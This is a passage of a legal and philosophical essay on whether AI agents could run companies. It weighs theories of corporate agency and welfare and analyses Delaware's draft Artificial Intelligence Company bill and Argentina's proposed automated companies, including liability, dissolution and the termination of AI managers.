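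Most of this resistance would exist without company status. If Ruth had owned the AI herself and borrowed against it, she and the bank would have had the same reasons to oppose its freedom. AI is already property, so a law that let it run companies would not remove any protection. The law might even help, because officials could use a register of AI-run companies to find many of the AIs that might need protection.

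Company status could still make things somewhat worse. It would encourage people to invest in businesses that depend on owning an AI. It might also persuade the public that AI already had rights, when only the companies did.

State laws against AI personhood would more directly entrench an AI's lack of legal standing. Idaho's 2022 statute was the first in the United States, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in *California Law Review Online*. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) examines these statutes and includes a caution about judges deferring to legislatures. If judges do defer, new evidence of sentience would not help an AI until the legislature changed the law. AIs could still run companies in such a state without being recognised as legal persons.

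The law can reasonably give AI-run companies legal powers before anyone has settled whether AIs are sentient, provided that it keeps later protections practical. It could forbid lenders from taking an AI as collateral, require owners to store the AIs they replace, and require a review if serious evidence of sentience appears.

Suppose that Ruth had replaced her AI at the end of each of the first four years. With no duty to store the old ones, she could have deleted all four before the evidence appeared. If storage cost $500 a year for each AI, keeping them until the end of year five would have cost $5,000 in total. A court could then decide what to do with them, though nobody could undo any suffering they had experienced while working.

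## Whether corporations are really agents without welfare

On the usual view, corporations act but nothing is good or bad for them, so dissolving Ruth's bookkeeping company would not wrong the company. The argument from corporations to AI agents relies on this view. If corporations had welfare interests, they would not show that something can hold legal powers without such interests, and if they were not agents, they would be a poor model for AI agents. Philosophers have challenged both the claim that corporations are agents and the claim that they lack welfare.

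### How a company could have intentions of its own

Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are moral persons because of how they make decisions. A company has a chart of who reports to whom, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's rather than one employee's. French called the chart and rules together the corporate internal decision structure.

Suppose a dispatcher at a delivery company proposes a shorter route, her manager checks the cost, and the board approves it under a policy of saving fuel. The dispatcher may have wanted to get home earlier, and one director may have voted yes to please the chair. On French's account, the company's own reason is still to save fuel, because its policies supply that reason. The same events are both a series of human acts and an intentional act by the company.

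French concluded that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons" with the rights and duties that moral persons ordinarily have. This goes well beyond his argument, since having a procedure for forming intentions does not show that a company can be wronged. A critic can also reply that the company's "intention" is only a convenient label for what several people did.

Christian List and Philip Pettit answer this criticism in their book *Group Agency* (2011) by arguing that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Maya are the safety committee of a large delivery company. Under its policy, a van may cross the mountains in winter if its brakes are sound and the road is clear, and otherwise it must stay in the depot. They vote as follows:

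| | Are the brakes sound? | Is the road clear? | Should the van go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Maya | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority finds that the van meets both conditions and that it should still stay behind. The committee could vote only on whether the van should go, but then it could not explain its decision by its findings on the conditions. Or it could vote on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results, but then the van would go even though two of the three members think it should not.

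The company can even make a decision that every member would have rejected. Suppose the policy also requires a rested driver, and each of the three members doubts a different condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company sends the van, although all three members would have kept it in the depot.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) draws on a general result of this kind. A group's judgments may depend entirely on its members' opinions, but its judgment on one question may also depend on their opinions about other questions. He also argues that economists need to treat firms as having goals to explain what they do. If the best explanation of a thing's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, he thinks we should provisionally accept that it is one. A crowd of pedestrians would fail this test. So would workers on strike, because the individual workers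 are still the ones acting.

### Whether only the members act

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that a company does anything beyond what its people do. In 1983 he argued that moral responsibility for an act belongs only to whoever originated it by moving their own body. On this view, when a delivery van hits a cyclist, the driver may be morally responsible because he pressed the accelerator, but the company cannot be.

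His later paper, *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), traces a central argument for separate corporate agents to the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. Four people may be able to carry a piano that none could carry alone, but there is no fifth entity doing the lifting. Similarly, the three committee members may have sent the van together even though no single member sent it.

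In a 1981 discussion of intentions, Michael Keeley distinguished the goals people have for a company from the goals of the company itself. One person may want the company to grow while another wants it to pay dividends, but on Keeley's view the company has no goal of its own beyond these.

The piano example is a good reply to anyone who infers a separate agent just because no individual did the whole task. It is less effective against the committee example with three conditions, where every member thinks the van should stay but it is sent anyway under the committee's procedure. Still, the members accepted that procedure and could have changed it once they saw the result. The committee example is a reason to talk about the company's judgment, but it doesn't show that the members are blameless.

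List agrees that people are responsible for a company's acts if they knowingly carry them out, authorise them or design the rules that produce them, but he doubts that this always accounts for all of the responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster.

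List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible over and above their members, which would support corporate civil and even criminal liability. Holding a company responsible could fill the gap when no human is responsible for a harm, but wanting to fill that gap is not evidence that the company is a responsible agent. List points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because no human is.

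A company with settled procedures seems to be an agent in List's sense, since it keeps records of how things are, has goals and acts on them. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is anything more than people organised in a certain way. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people coordinate, and asks whether groups really exist.

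Velasquez's objection does not apply to AI agents in the same way, because an AI agent can order 500 boxes without an employee placing the order. AI agents might therefore be agents even if companies are not. That would strengthen the case for giving AI agents legal powers, but it would make companies a weaker precedent.

### Moral agency without feelings

Dogs and chess programs can pursue goals, but hardly anyone blames them for doing wrong. List says that a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment. It also needs the relevant information and control over what it does. He thinks some companies qualify. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and if someone tells a company that its vans are dangerous, it can consider the complaint, defend itself or change its policy.

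In *If You Tickle Us* (2013), Kendy Hess argues that a company can be a moral agent without being a person with rights like a human's. People need rights because they are vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation, Hess argues, and a company can be a moral agent without having such experiences. This is a reply to the many people who deny that companies are moral agents because they find the idea of companies having human-like rights absurd. The business ethicist Tom Donaldson had earlier tried to separate moral agency from personhood. Amy Sepinwall sympathises with his aim but argues that the strategy fails in the form that he and others have given it.

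In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), Hess asks whether a company could meet the standards of Immanuel Kant, whose ethics makes heavy demands on moral agents. She considers three levels:

- The company acts on principles that everyone could follow, and never treats people merely as tools. For example, it might refuse to send out exhausted drivers.
- It adopts these principles for itself and follows them because they are right.
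- It takes account of information that people get through empathy. A manager might realise that a policy humiliates drivers, and the company might change the policy as a result.

Hess concludes that companies can reach all three levels without being conscious.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent. Carissa Véliz imagines a "moral zombie", a creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. If someone asks it to get off her foot because it hurts, it moves. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is really responding to her reason. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

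1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, it must understand why something matters and care about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do this.
4. So a being without feelings is not a moral agent.

She cites psychopaths to support her view. They can be intelligent and can report what others consider wrong, but they lack guilt and sympathy, and she thinks this prevents them from being full moral agents. The example supports the idea that moral emotions matter, but it is weaker evidence that sentience matters, because psychopaths are sentient.

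Véliz denies that behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one, because a program follows stand-ins for morality rather than morality itself. A program designed never to make people cry, for example, might refuse to vaccinate children. She also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. These points are largely out of date for current AI agents, which can see why a vaccination is worth a few tears and often change a plan when a user explains whom it would harm. Her central claim still stands, because a moral zombie would by definition do all of this too.

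Véliz's more important reply is a practical worry, shared by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, that blaming the machine would let its designers and owners avoid responsibility. But this doesn't show that software could never be responsible.

Hess's case is easier to make for ordinary companies than for companies run entirely by AI. An ordinary company's empathy comes from its employees, who know what humiliation feels like. An AI has been trained on a great deal of text about humiliation, but on Véliz's view it could not understand humiliation if it felt nothing. List accepts that a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, but he thinks engineers might give an AI the same ability by other means.

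### Why legal liability does not depend on the answer

Even if Véliz is right, a court could order an AI-run company to pay damages. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, judged by an objective standard, and do not need to know whether the defendant felt concern for the victim. If an AI agent sends out a van after reading that its brakes are failing, the decision is careless whether or not the agent understands pain.

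List credits an anonymous reviewer with suggesting two ways legal responsibility might arise without moral agency. The AI itself might be legally responsible because it acted unreasonably, or whoever deployed it might be liable for what it did, as an employer is when an employee causes an accident at work. Strict liability would go further and make the owner or operator pay even if nobody had been careless.

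Véliz says that locking up a robot would be only for show, because the robot would not value its freedom. Solum had similar doubts about punishing a program, but those doubts do not apply to compensation, which is worth as much to a victim whether or not the company paying it feels sorry. Véliz's objection is stronger when applied to punishment for crimes that require a guilty state of mind.

The law already holds companies liable without settling whether they deserve blame. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and lying, and agreed to pay $4.5 billion in fines. Shoemaker (2019) puts its criminal and civil payments at more than $42 billion, but warns against confusing this kind of responsibility with the blame people direct at each other. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) examine the analogy between corporate and AI responsibility.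 They consider it hardly worth asking whether the law can hold a non-human agent responsible, since it already does.

List would nevertheless restrict AI in high-stakes settings. Regulators would permit an autonomous system only if it was itself fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives took full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because such AI is technically hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible.

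### Whether things can go well or badly for a company

Most philosophers who think companies are agents still deny that anyone can owe them anything for their own sake. Kenneth Silver argues, however, that anyone who accepts that companies are agents should also accept that they meet each of five proposed standards for moral status, or at least should not be confident that they fail. The standards are having ends, having intellectual abilities, being able to care, being sentient and having conscious experiences.

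Silver's argument is easiest to see in the case of ends. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and microscopic organisms. A company also seems to have a good of its own, since it can gain or lose customers, grow or go bankrupt. Silver adds that a decision could benefit the company in the long run even if every current shareholder, employee and customer had left by then, so the benefit does not seem to go only to its present members.

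It might still benefit whoever comes next. "Good for" also has more than one meaning. Regular oil changes are good for a van, but nobody wrongs the van by skipping one. Silver can reply that a van has no goals, while his opponents accept that companies do. Whether meeting those goals is good for the company itself depends on what welfare is.

On one popular theory, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. On List and Pettit's account, companies have states that play the role of desires. If those states are enough for welfare, then every agent has welfare, including companies and AI agents with goals. Someone who thinks an agent can lack welfare must therefore say either that only desires accompanied by consciousness count, or that welfare consists of something else, such as pleasant experiences.

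Anand Vaidya (2025) argues in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* that companies have moral standing because they have computational intelligence tied to preferences, not because they are sentient. The same reasoning would extend to many AI agents, so on his view a legislature could not give them legal powers and assume that nothing was owed to them.

On Silver's view, a company can have some moral status without having a right to life or a vote, and he leaves open how much consideration it deserves. Someone who finds even this absurd can take that as a reason to deny that companies are agents. That would preserve the claim that companies lack welfare, but companies would then be less like AI agents.

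### Whether a group can be conscious

If welfare requires consciousness, the question becomes whether a group of people could have experiences of its own, separate from those of its members. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should take this seriously. Materialists hold that everything that exists is physical, including minds. Eric Schwitzgebel, whose doubts about corporate personhood for AI came up earlier, leads them from rabbits to the United States:

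1. Rabbits are conscious, because their brains and bodies resemble ours.
2. Aliens that behaved very much as we do would also be conscious, even if their bodies were very different.
3. Some of these aliens might have parts spread out in space, so being spread out does not rule out consciousness.
4. The United States processes complex information, monitors itself and pursues goals, so it meets the same standards.
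5. So the United States is probably conscious.

In a 2012 blog post about an early draft, Schwitzgebel left open whether to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a reason to treat the United States differently, or become more sceptical about this kind of metaphysics. His argument is therefore better evidence that our theories of consciousness have serious problems than that the United States is conscious.

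In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher François Kammerer proposed a principle that would justify this denial. Schwitzgebel (2016) replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seemed ad hoc and might not rule out consciousness in every existing group. He also found it unintuitive that a group's consciousness would depend on details of its members' internal structure.

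List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives a tentative argument against group consciousness based on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system affect one another. Emails and meetings connect employees far more loosely than dense connections and constant feedback link neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The theory also implies that when two systems overlap, only the more integrated one is conscious, so the employees' brains would be conscious and the company would not.

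This argument depends on the theory, which many neuroscientists reject. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that List dismisses the possibility of group experience too quickly even on his own terms, because groups could in principle achieve the necessary integration. A group's experience would probably be very unlike that of its members.

Even a conscious company might not have welfare. Véliz notes that a being could conceivably have experiences without pleasure, pain or emotion. If nothing felt good or bad to a company, it would have no welfare interests on an account that bases welfare on pleasant and unpleasant experience. If some things did feel good or bad to it, nobody would know which events felt worse than others.

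### Companies and AI agents compared

List suggests that a company is itself a kind of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures in place of electronic hardware. But he also notes several differences, which affect how far the precedent carries over:

| | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to humans | Consists partly of people | People usually design it and start it, but are not parts of it |
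| Running without humans | Needs its members to act | May need little or no human input once it is running |
| Answering moral criticism | May rely on its members' ability to do so | Needs some other mechanism |
| Consciousness | List thinks it very unlikely | List doubts it for AI on ordinary computers, but not for every future system |

List's doubts in 2021 about conscious AI were based on hardware. According to integrated information theory, running more capable software does not make an ordinary computer conscious, so the progress since then would make no difference. A machine whose physical circuits worked more like a brain might be conscious. If consciousness depends only on what a system does, software on ordinary hardware could become conscious, but Schwitzgebel's argument that a large group could be conscious would also be harder to reject.

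So companies give us little reason to think that AI agents lack welfare, because a brain-like machine might feel something even if no company ever will.

### What the precedent is worth on each view

The value of the precedent depends on whether companies are agents and whether they have welfare:

| Are companies agents? | Do they have welfare? | What follows for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The precedent is strongest. Agents without welfare already hold legal powers. |
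| No | No | Legal powers do not require welfare, but humans have always exercised them. Supporters must show separately that software could. |
| Yes | Yes | Companies are like AI agents, but do not show that an agent can hold powers without having welfare. They may even be a warning about granting powers without protections. |
| No | Yes | Companies are a poor model. They show only that lawmakers will grant powers before settling who or what has welfare. |

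Legal powers do not require welfare, even if working companies have it. A Delaware corporation gets its legal powers when its founder files the certificate, before it has hired anyone or opened a bank account. Silver's argument concerns companies that deliberate and pursue goals, and Schwitzgebel's concerns a country of more than 300 million people. Neither gives any reason to think that an empty company has welfare. But an empty company is not much of an agent either, so we can learn little from it about what would happen if the holder of the powers started making its own decisions.

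The dispute between Hess and Véliz matters more for blame than for legal powers. If Hess is right, and her argument extends to AI, people could reasonably blame an AI agent as well as its owners. If Véliz is right, only humans could deserve blame, but an AI-run company could still own property, make contracts and pay damages. A court could not determine from either view whether the AI had welfare.

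Evidence could narrow the disagreement about agency. Researchers could test whether they predict a company's decisions better from its policies and goals than from its managers' private opinions. If they do, that would support List, though Velasquez could reply that policies and goals are just facts about what people have agreed to do. Resolving the disagreement about welfare requires a theory of consciousness that scientists have tested on humans and animals, where they have the best evidence, and can then apply to groups and machines. It also requires settling whether a being without consciousness can have welfare, which no experiment on companies or computers can do.

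## Who holds the rights in the Delaware and Argentine bills

Legislators can write company law without deciding whether companies are agents or have welfare. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed laws that would let AI run companies. Such a law could give legal powers to the AI, the company it runs, or the company's owner, though some press reports described the proposals as giving AI a legal identity. Delaware's draft is detailed enough to show who would hold the powers.

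### An AI manager in an ordinary shop

An AI can already make business decisions without a new kind of company. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage. An AI agent called Luna handles the shop's stock, prices and daily operations, hires employees, and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

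Luna holds no rights under this arrangement. If it orders 200 candles, the business behind the shop owes the supplier, just as Ruth's company owed for the boxes her purchasing program ordered while she slept. The business also owes the employees their wages, and its owners could replace Luna at any time.

Delaware's draft bill would make an AI like Luna the official manager of a company, although the state currently requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. It would also limit what the owner has to pay for the AI's mistakes, but it would not let the AI own anything.

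### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

House Joint Resolution 7 led the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) to form a subcommittee under one of its members, Patrick Callahan. The subcommittee's task was to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance, which is a supervised trial in which businesses are exempt from some rules. The resulting draft is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026. Chapter 80 would set up the sandbox, and chapter 81 would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

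Under section 81-203, an AIC is separate from its owner and may have any lawful purpose except banking. Section 81-204 lets it sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever is necessary or convenient for its business. It must keep to a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, whereas an ordinary Delaware corporation may just say that it will do anything lawful.

Section 81-301 makes an AI agent the company's manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and pursues predetermined goals without routine human supervision. The manager must follow the company's operating agreement and document every action.

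The AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. Under section 81-102, the member can be a human being or one of several kinds of Delaware company. During the trial, however, only an "entity" can apply to take part, and section 8001 excludes individuals from that term, so Ruth would need a holding company to own her AIC. One AIC may not own another, which prevents the simplest chain of AI-run companies.

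The member must also give the AIC's registered agent the contact details of a human representative. The draft does not make this person liable for the company's debts, so a victim could contact her but could not make her pay unless she had done something wrong herself.

Section 8007 of the draft allows an AIC to test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity. Read literally, this would let an AIC supply other businesses but not run a shop like Andon Market, which sells to individual shoppers. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's principal author, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do.

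### What the AI itself receives

Section 81-102 of the Delaware bill includes an AI agent in its definition of "person" when that word refers to the manager. The definition is mainly there so that other sections work, such as the one on when a "person" knows a fact. It gives the AI no property and no right to go to court, so it doesn't make the AI a legal person, though the line might suggest that when read alone. A state that forbids AI personhood, as Idaho does, could reword this definition and pass most of the rest without contradicting its ban.

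Several provisions of the Delaware draft make clear that the legal entity would belong to the member, although *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft as giving an AI agent its own entity.

Under section 81-206, the operating agreement binds the AI, but only the company and the member may enforce it. If the agreement promised the AI extra computing time after each profitable quarter and the member broke that promise, the AI could not enforce it. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI would have duties under the agreement but no claims. A court could do little to enforce even those duties, because the AI would own nothing that a judge could order it to hand over.

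Section 81-702 allows only the member to sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. If a customer refused to pay a $500 bill, the AI could send reminders and draft the court papers, but the member would have to sue. Supporters have described this differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the company can sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz also said that AI agents might file lawsuits.

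The AI could sign contracts that bound the company and, under section 81-406, decide to distribute profits. But the draft defines a distribution as a transfer to the member, so the AI could not pay itself this way. Under section 81-205, the member could also retrain the AI or change its abilities, and would have to amend the operating agreement only if the change made the agreement's summary of the AI incorrect.

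The rules on replacing an AI manager show most clearly that the company belongs to its member. If an AIC loses its AI manager, section 81-301 gives the member 30 days to appoint another, and the member runs the business in the meantime. Suppose Ruth's holding company removes the AI on 1 March and installs a newer model on 20 March. The AIC still owns the van the old AI bought and can still collect on the contracts the old AI signed, and that AI has no claim to either.

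Losing the member is far more serious, because an AIC without a member is dissolved under section 81-601. A member automatically stops being the member if it goes bankrupt or is itself dissolved. The dissolution rule would also prevent anyone from using an AIC for Bayern's scheme, in which the founder of an LLC withdraws and leaves software in control.

The AI's position is therefore close to that of the AI in Brensing's two-tier company, or of a Roman slave managing a *peculium*. Because the AI would keep none of the profits, the trial could not test Salib and Goldstein's theory that trade would make AIs peaceful.

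### Who pays for the harm

Under section 81-303, the AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. The member is also not liable for the company's acts merely because the company was its instrument or agent, provided that the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. Section 81-102 defines this with five conditions:

- The company is able to continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its kind of business.
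- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State.
- It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

Suppose the minimum is $25,000, and Ruth's AIC has $25,000 in cash, a van worth $30,000 and no debts. It passes the last two tests because its total assets of $55,000 are above the minimum and it has enough cash. Then the van injures Grace, who wins $200,000 in court. Without insurance, the AIC can pay her at most $55,000. Under ordinary limited liability, she would lose the remaining $145,000.

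Sections 81-402 and 81-403 might help Grace, because they require the member to add capital as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised and let a creditor enforce this duty. After the judgment, the AIC needs assets of more than $225,000 and has only $55,000. Read literally, the draft would require Ruth's holding company to add just over $170,000, and Grace could sue to enforce this. The holding company would then have very little limited liability left.

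A court might resist this reading because, under section 81-303, membership alone does not make the member liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise." The draft has no rule for reconciling these sections. This gap gives some support to the law professor Ann Lipton, who, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended.

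Another law professor, Andrew Baker, has the opposite worry. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he finds the liability shield too generous and lacking a well-developed justification. Baker's criticism is stronger if courts read the duty to add capital narrowly, while Lipton's is stronger if they read it literally.

Even on the literal reading, Grace could collect only what the holding company had. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital when it applies, but the continuing duty in chapter 81 concerns the AIC's capital, not the member's. Ruth could meet the initial requirement and later take most of the money out of her holding company, unless officials added a rule against this or a court set the transfers aside.

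Despite the shield, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. So a holding company that told its AI to send out uninsured vans could not avoid liability by saying that it had never read the insurance rules.

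The exceptions do not cover a harmful decision within the company's purpose that nobody at the holding company ordered or saw. Section 81-302 still allows other law to hold the member liable for its own conduct, so Grace might win by proving that the member chose the AI carelessly. If the member chose carefully, she would depend on the AIC's money, its insurance and the disputed duty to add capital.

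### What the law presumes the AI knows

An AI-run company may have no employee who knew about a danger, so section 81-103 of the draft presumes that both the AI and the company know any fact the AI possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. If the AI has a mechanic's report about failing brakes, for example, the company is presumed to know about them.

The word "derive" makes this presumption very broad. An AI that has learned chemistry could work out that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The company would be presumed to know this even if nobody had asked the AI about it. A human manager who had studied chemistry could say she had forgotten. The company could probably try to rebut the presumption, but that might be difficult if the model is very capable.

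The AI is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. Courts normally infer less about people's intent. A driver who foreseeably injures someone by speeding is usually careless but did not intend the injury. Under the draft, an AI that foreseeably injured Grace by sending out a faulty van would be presumed to have intended the injury.

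The presumption could harm the people it is meant to help. Insurance policies often exclude harm that the insured party intended, so an insurer might cite the presumption to avoid paying Grace. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the presumption does not affect insurance claims.

Neither presumption applies to the member. A court could find that the AIC knew about the brakes and intended the result, but that Ruth's holding company knew nothing and was still protected.

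### How an AIC ends

Section 81-601 lists the ordinary ways an AIC can be dissolved. It ends when an event specified in its operating agreement occurs, when its member decides to end it, or when it has no member. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general may also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it for cause. Cause includes having no AI agent for 30 days in a row, having too little capital, acting outside the statement of purpose and breaking the law. The court may choose a milder remedy instead.

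Section 8009 lets officials act much faster. The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, administers the sandbox. The administrator may immediately suspend or revoke a participant's place in it and order the AIC dissolved. The administrator needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe that the participant has committed, is committing or is about to commit a listed wrong. The list includes crimes and unfair trade practices, but also anything contrary to public policy or harmful to the state's interests.

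The participant can appeal to the Sandbox Committee, which has ten voting members. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of the others. The draft allows no further appeal of the committee's decision on suspension or revocation, including judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law. A participant might still try to argue in court that this violated its constitutional rights.

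Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC. Section 8009 would also let officials dissolve one without a judge. An ordinary Delaware corporation is far better protected against dissolution, so Schwitzgebel's remark that corporations can be dissolved at will is closer to the truth for an AIC.

One argument for making an AIC this easy to end is that participants volunteer for the trial and know that it is temporary. They must finish their test within 24 months, the sandbox closes after 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. Under section 81-803, the state cancels an AIC that has not paid its annual tax for three years, but no AIC would exist long enough for that to happen without an extension.

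Dissolution takes control away from the AI. Under section 81-602, the member winds up the business or, for good cause, a court-appointed receiver does. The AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time if this makes its assets worth more. The AIC may write to known creditors and give them at least 120 days to claim. A creditor whose claim is rejected has 90 days to sue. The AIC may also publish a newspaper notice, after which most other claimants have three years to sue. A creditor who claims late but within the limit can recover from the member only up to what the member received after dissolution.

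Section 81-605 lets the court appoint a guardian for claimants whom nobody has yet identified, such as people a product might later make ill. No provision appoints anyone to speak for the AI. Under section 81-606, creditors get paid first and the member gets the rest, so the AI gets nothing.

Section 8005 requires each applicant to swear that it is technically and operationally able to terminate its AI agent when the trial ends, or sooner if officials revoke the applicant's participation. The draft does not define "terminate", so an owner might delete the model, or might only cut off its access to the company's accounts and use the same model elsewhere. The owner does not have to store the AI's weights, and the AI has no right to object. If the AI had welfare interests, it would have no more protection than the bookkeeping AI that Ruth planned to delete.

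### The dispute over Delaware's draft

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. They argue in *Fortune* that a ban on autonomous businesses would fail. If the United States offers these businesses no legal form, they expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They say a legal form would make an AI business's conduct traceable and give victims a definite entity to sue.

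Callahan made a similar argument at a June meeting of his committee. According to Spotlight Delaware, he said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, and that it was unclear who was accountable when agents' transactions went wrong.

The bank is a poor example of missing accountability, because a business that lets software trade for it is already responsible for the trades. The responsible person is much harder to find when an agent's operator is anonymous. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to join a programme that asks for the applicant's name, address and criminal record, so the draft would mainly help trace companies that were already willing to be traced.

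Such companies would gain limited liability and possible exemptions from other rules. Zeberkiewicz said the incentive to take part would be the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Callahan could not predict which exemptions applicants would request, but under section 8006 the agency that administers a rule can refuse an exemption from it.

The better argument for the trial is that it would produce evidence. Companies would have to keep records, report problems and show in advance how they would shut the AI down. Legislators could then see how often AI managers caused losses and whether the capital requirements covered those losses.

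Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who wrote the article, both have an interest in the proposal. Nay's company is helping to build the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez would supervise the trial, and she told a June meeting that a new kind of company would bring a "huge benefit" to Delaware's revenues. Taxes and fees from companies already provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. These interests are a reason to want outsiders to see the trial's results, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

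The draft gives outsiders little access to information. An AIC's name, member and purpose would be public, but under section 8011 the state's freedom of information law would not cover the records that participants submit to the sandbox's officials. Those records include the application, which must describe the risks that the public would face. The committee may publish interim reports but must publish only a final one, within six months of the end of the last trial.

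In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to ask for documents, including details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The committee's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, cites potential harm and a lack of transparency. TechSpot reports that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

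As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. The draft would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass because it creates a new tax.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's proposal is part of a much larger reform by President Javier Milei's government, which wants to replace the companies law in force since 1972. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation committee in June 2026. The bill would add "automated companies" and blockchain-based DAOs, and would digitise company paperwork. It has raised concerns about liability,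 state control, money laundering and jobs. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) adds that the bill would reduce the state's role in how companies organise themselves.

Accounts of the Argentine bill differ on whether the AI would become a legal person. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), an EFE news agency report, reports that the bill would authorise non-human corporations and grant legal personality to AI. Experts told EFE that the bill was an unprecedented leap into the void and would make Argentina a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

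Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that regulates companies, is less alarmed. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), he says that the media have overstated what the bill contains, and that AI is not yet a subject of law in Argentina. He proposes giving AI legal personality in order to regulate it, which suggests he does not think the bill already does so. His account fits better with the idea of an automated *company*, an ordinary legal person that has AI making its decisions. La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) likewise calls the companies semi-autonomous.

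The most important issue for anyone harmed by such a company would be which humans had legal duties connected to it. One possible safeguard is a human representative, whom officials and victims could contact. Another is unlimited liability for the promoter, the person who sets the company up. Suppose an Argentine company had assets worth $55,000 and owed Grace $200,000. A representative could receive her court papers but would not have to pay her. A promoter with unlimited liability would owe her the $145,000 that the company's assets didn't cover, though she could collect it only if he had the money.

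If the final law required both, it would be hard to argue that it granted impunity. The promoter would be worse off than the owner of an ordinary company, and "non-human corporation" would be a misleading name for a business that a human had to be responsible for. If the law required neither, Argentina would come much closer to allowing the companies without human controllers that LoPucki feared.

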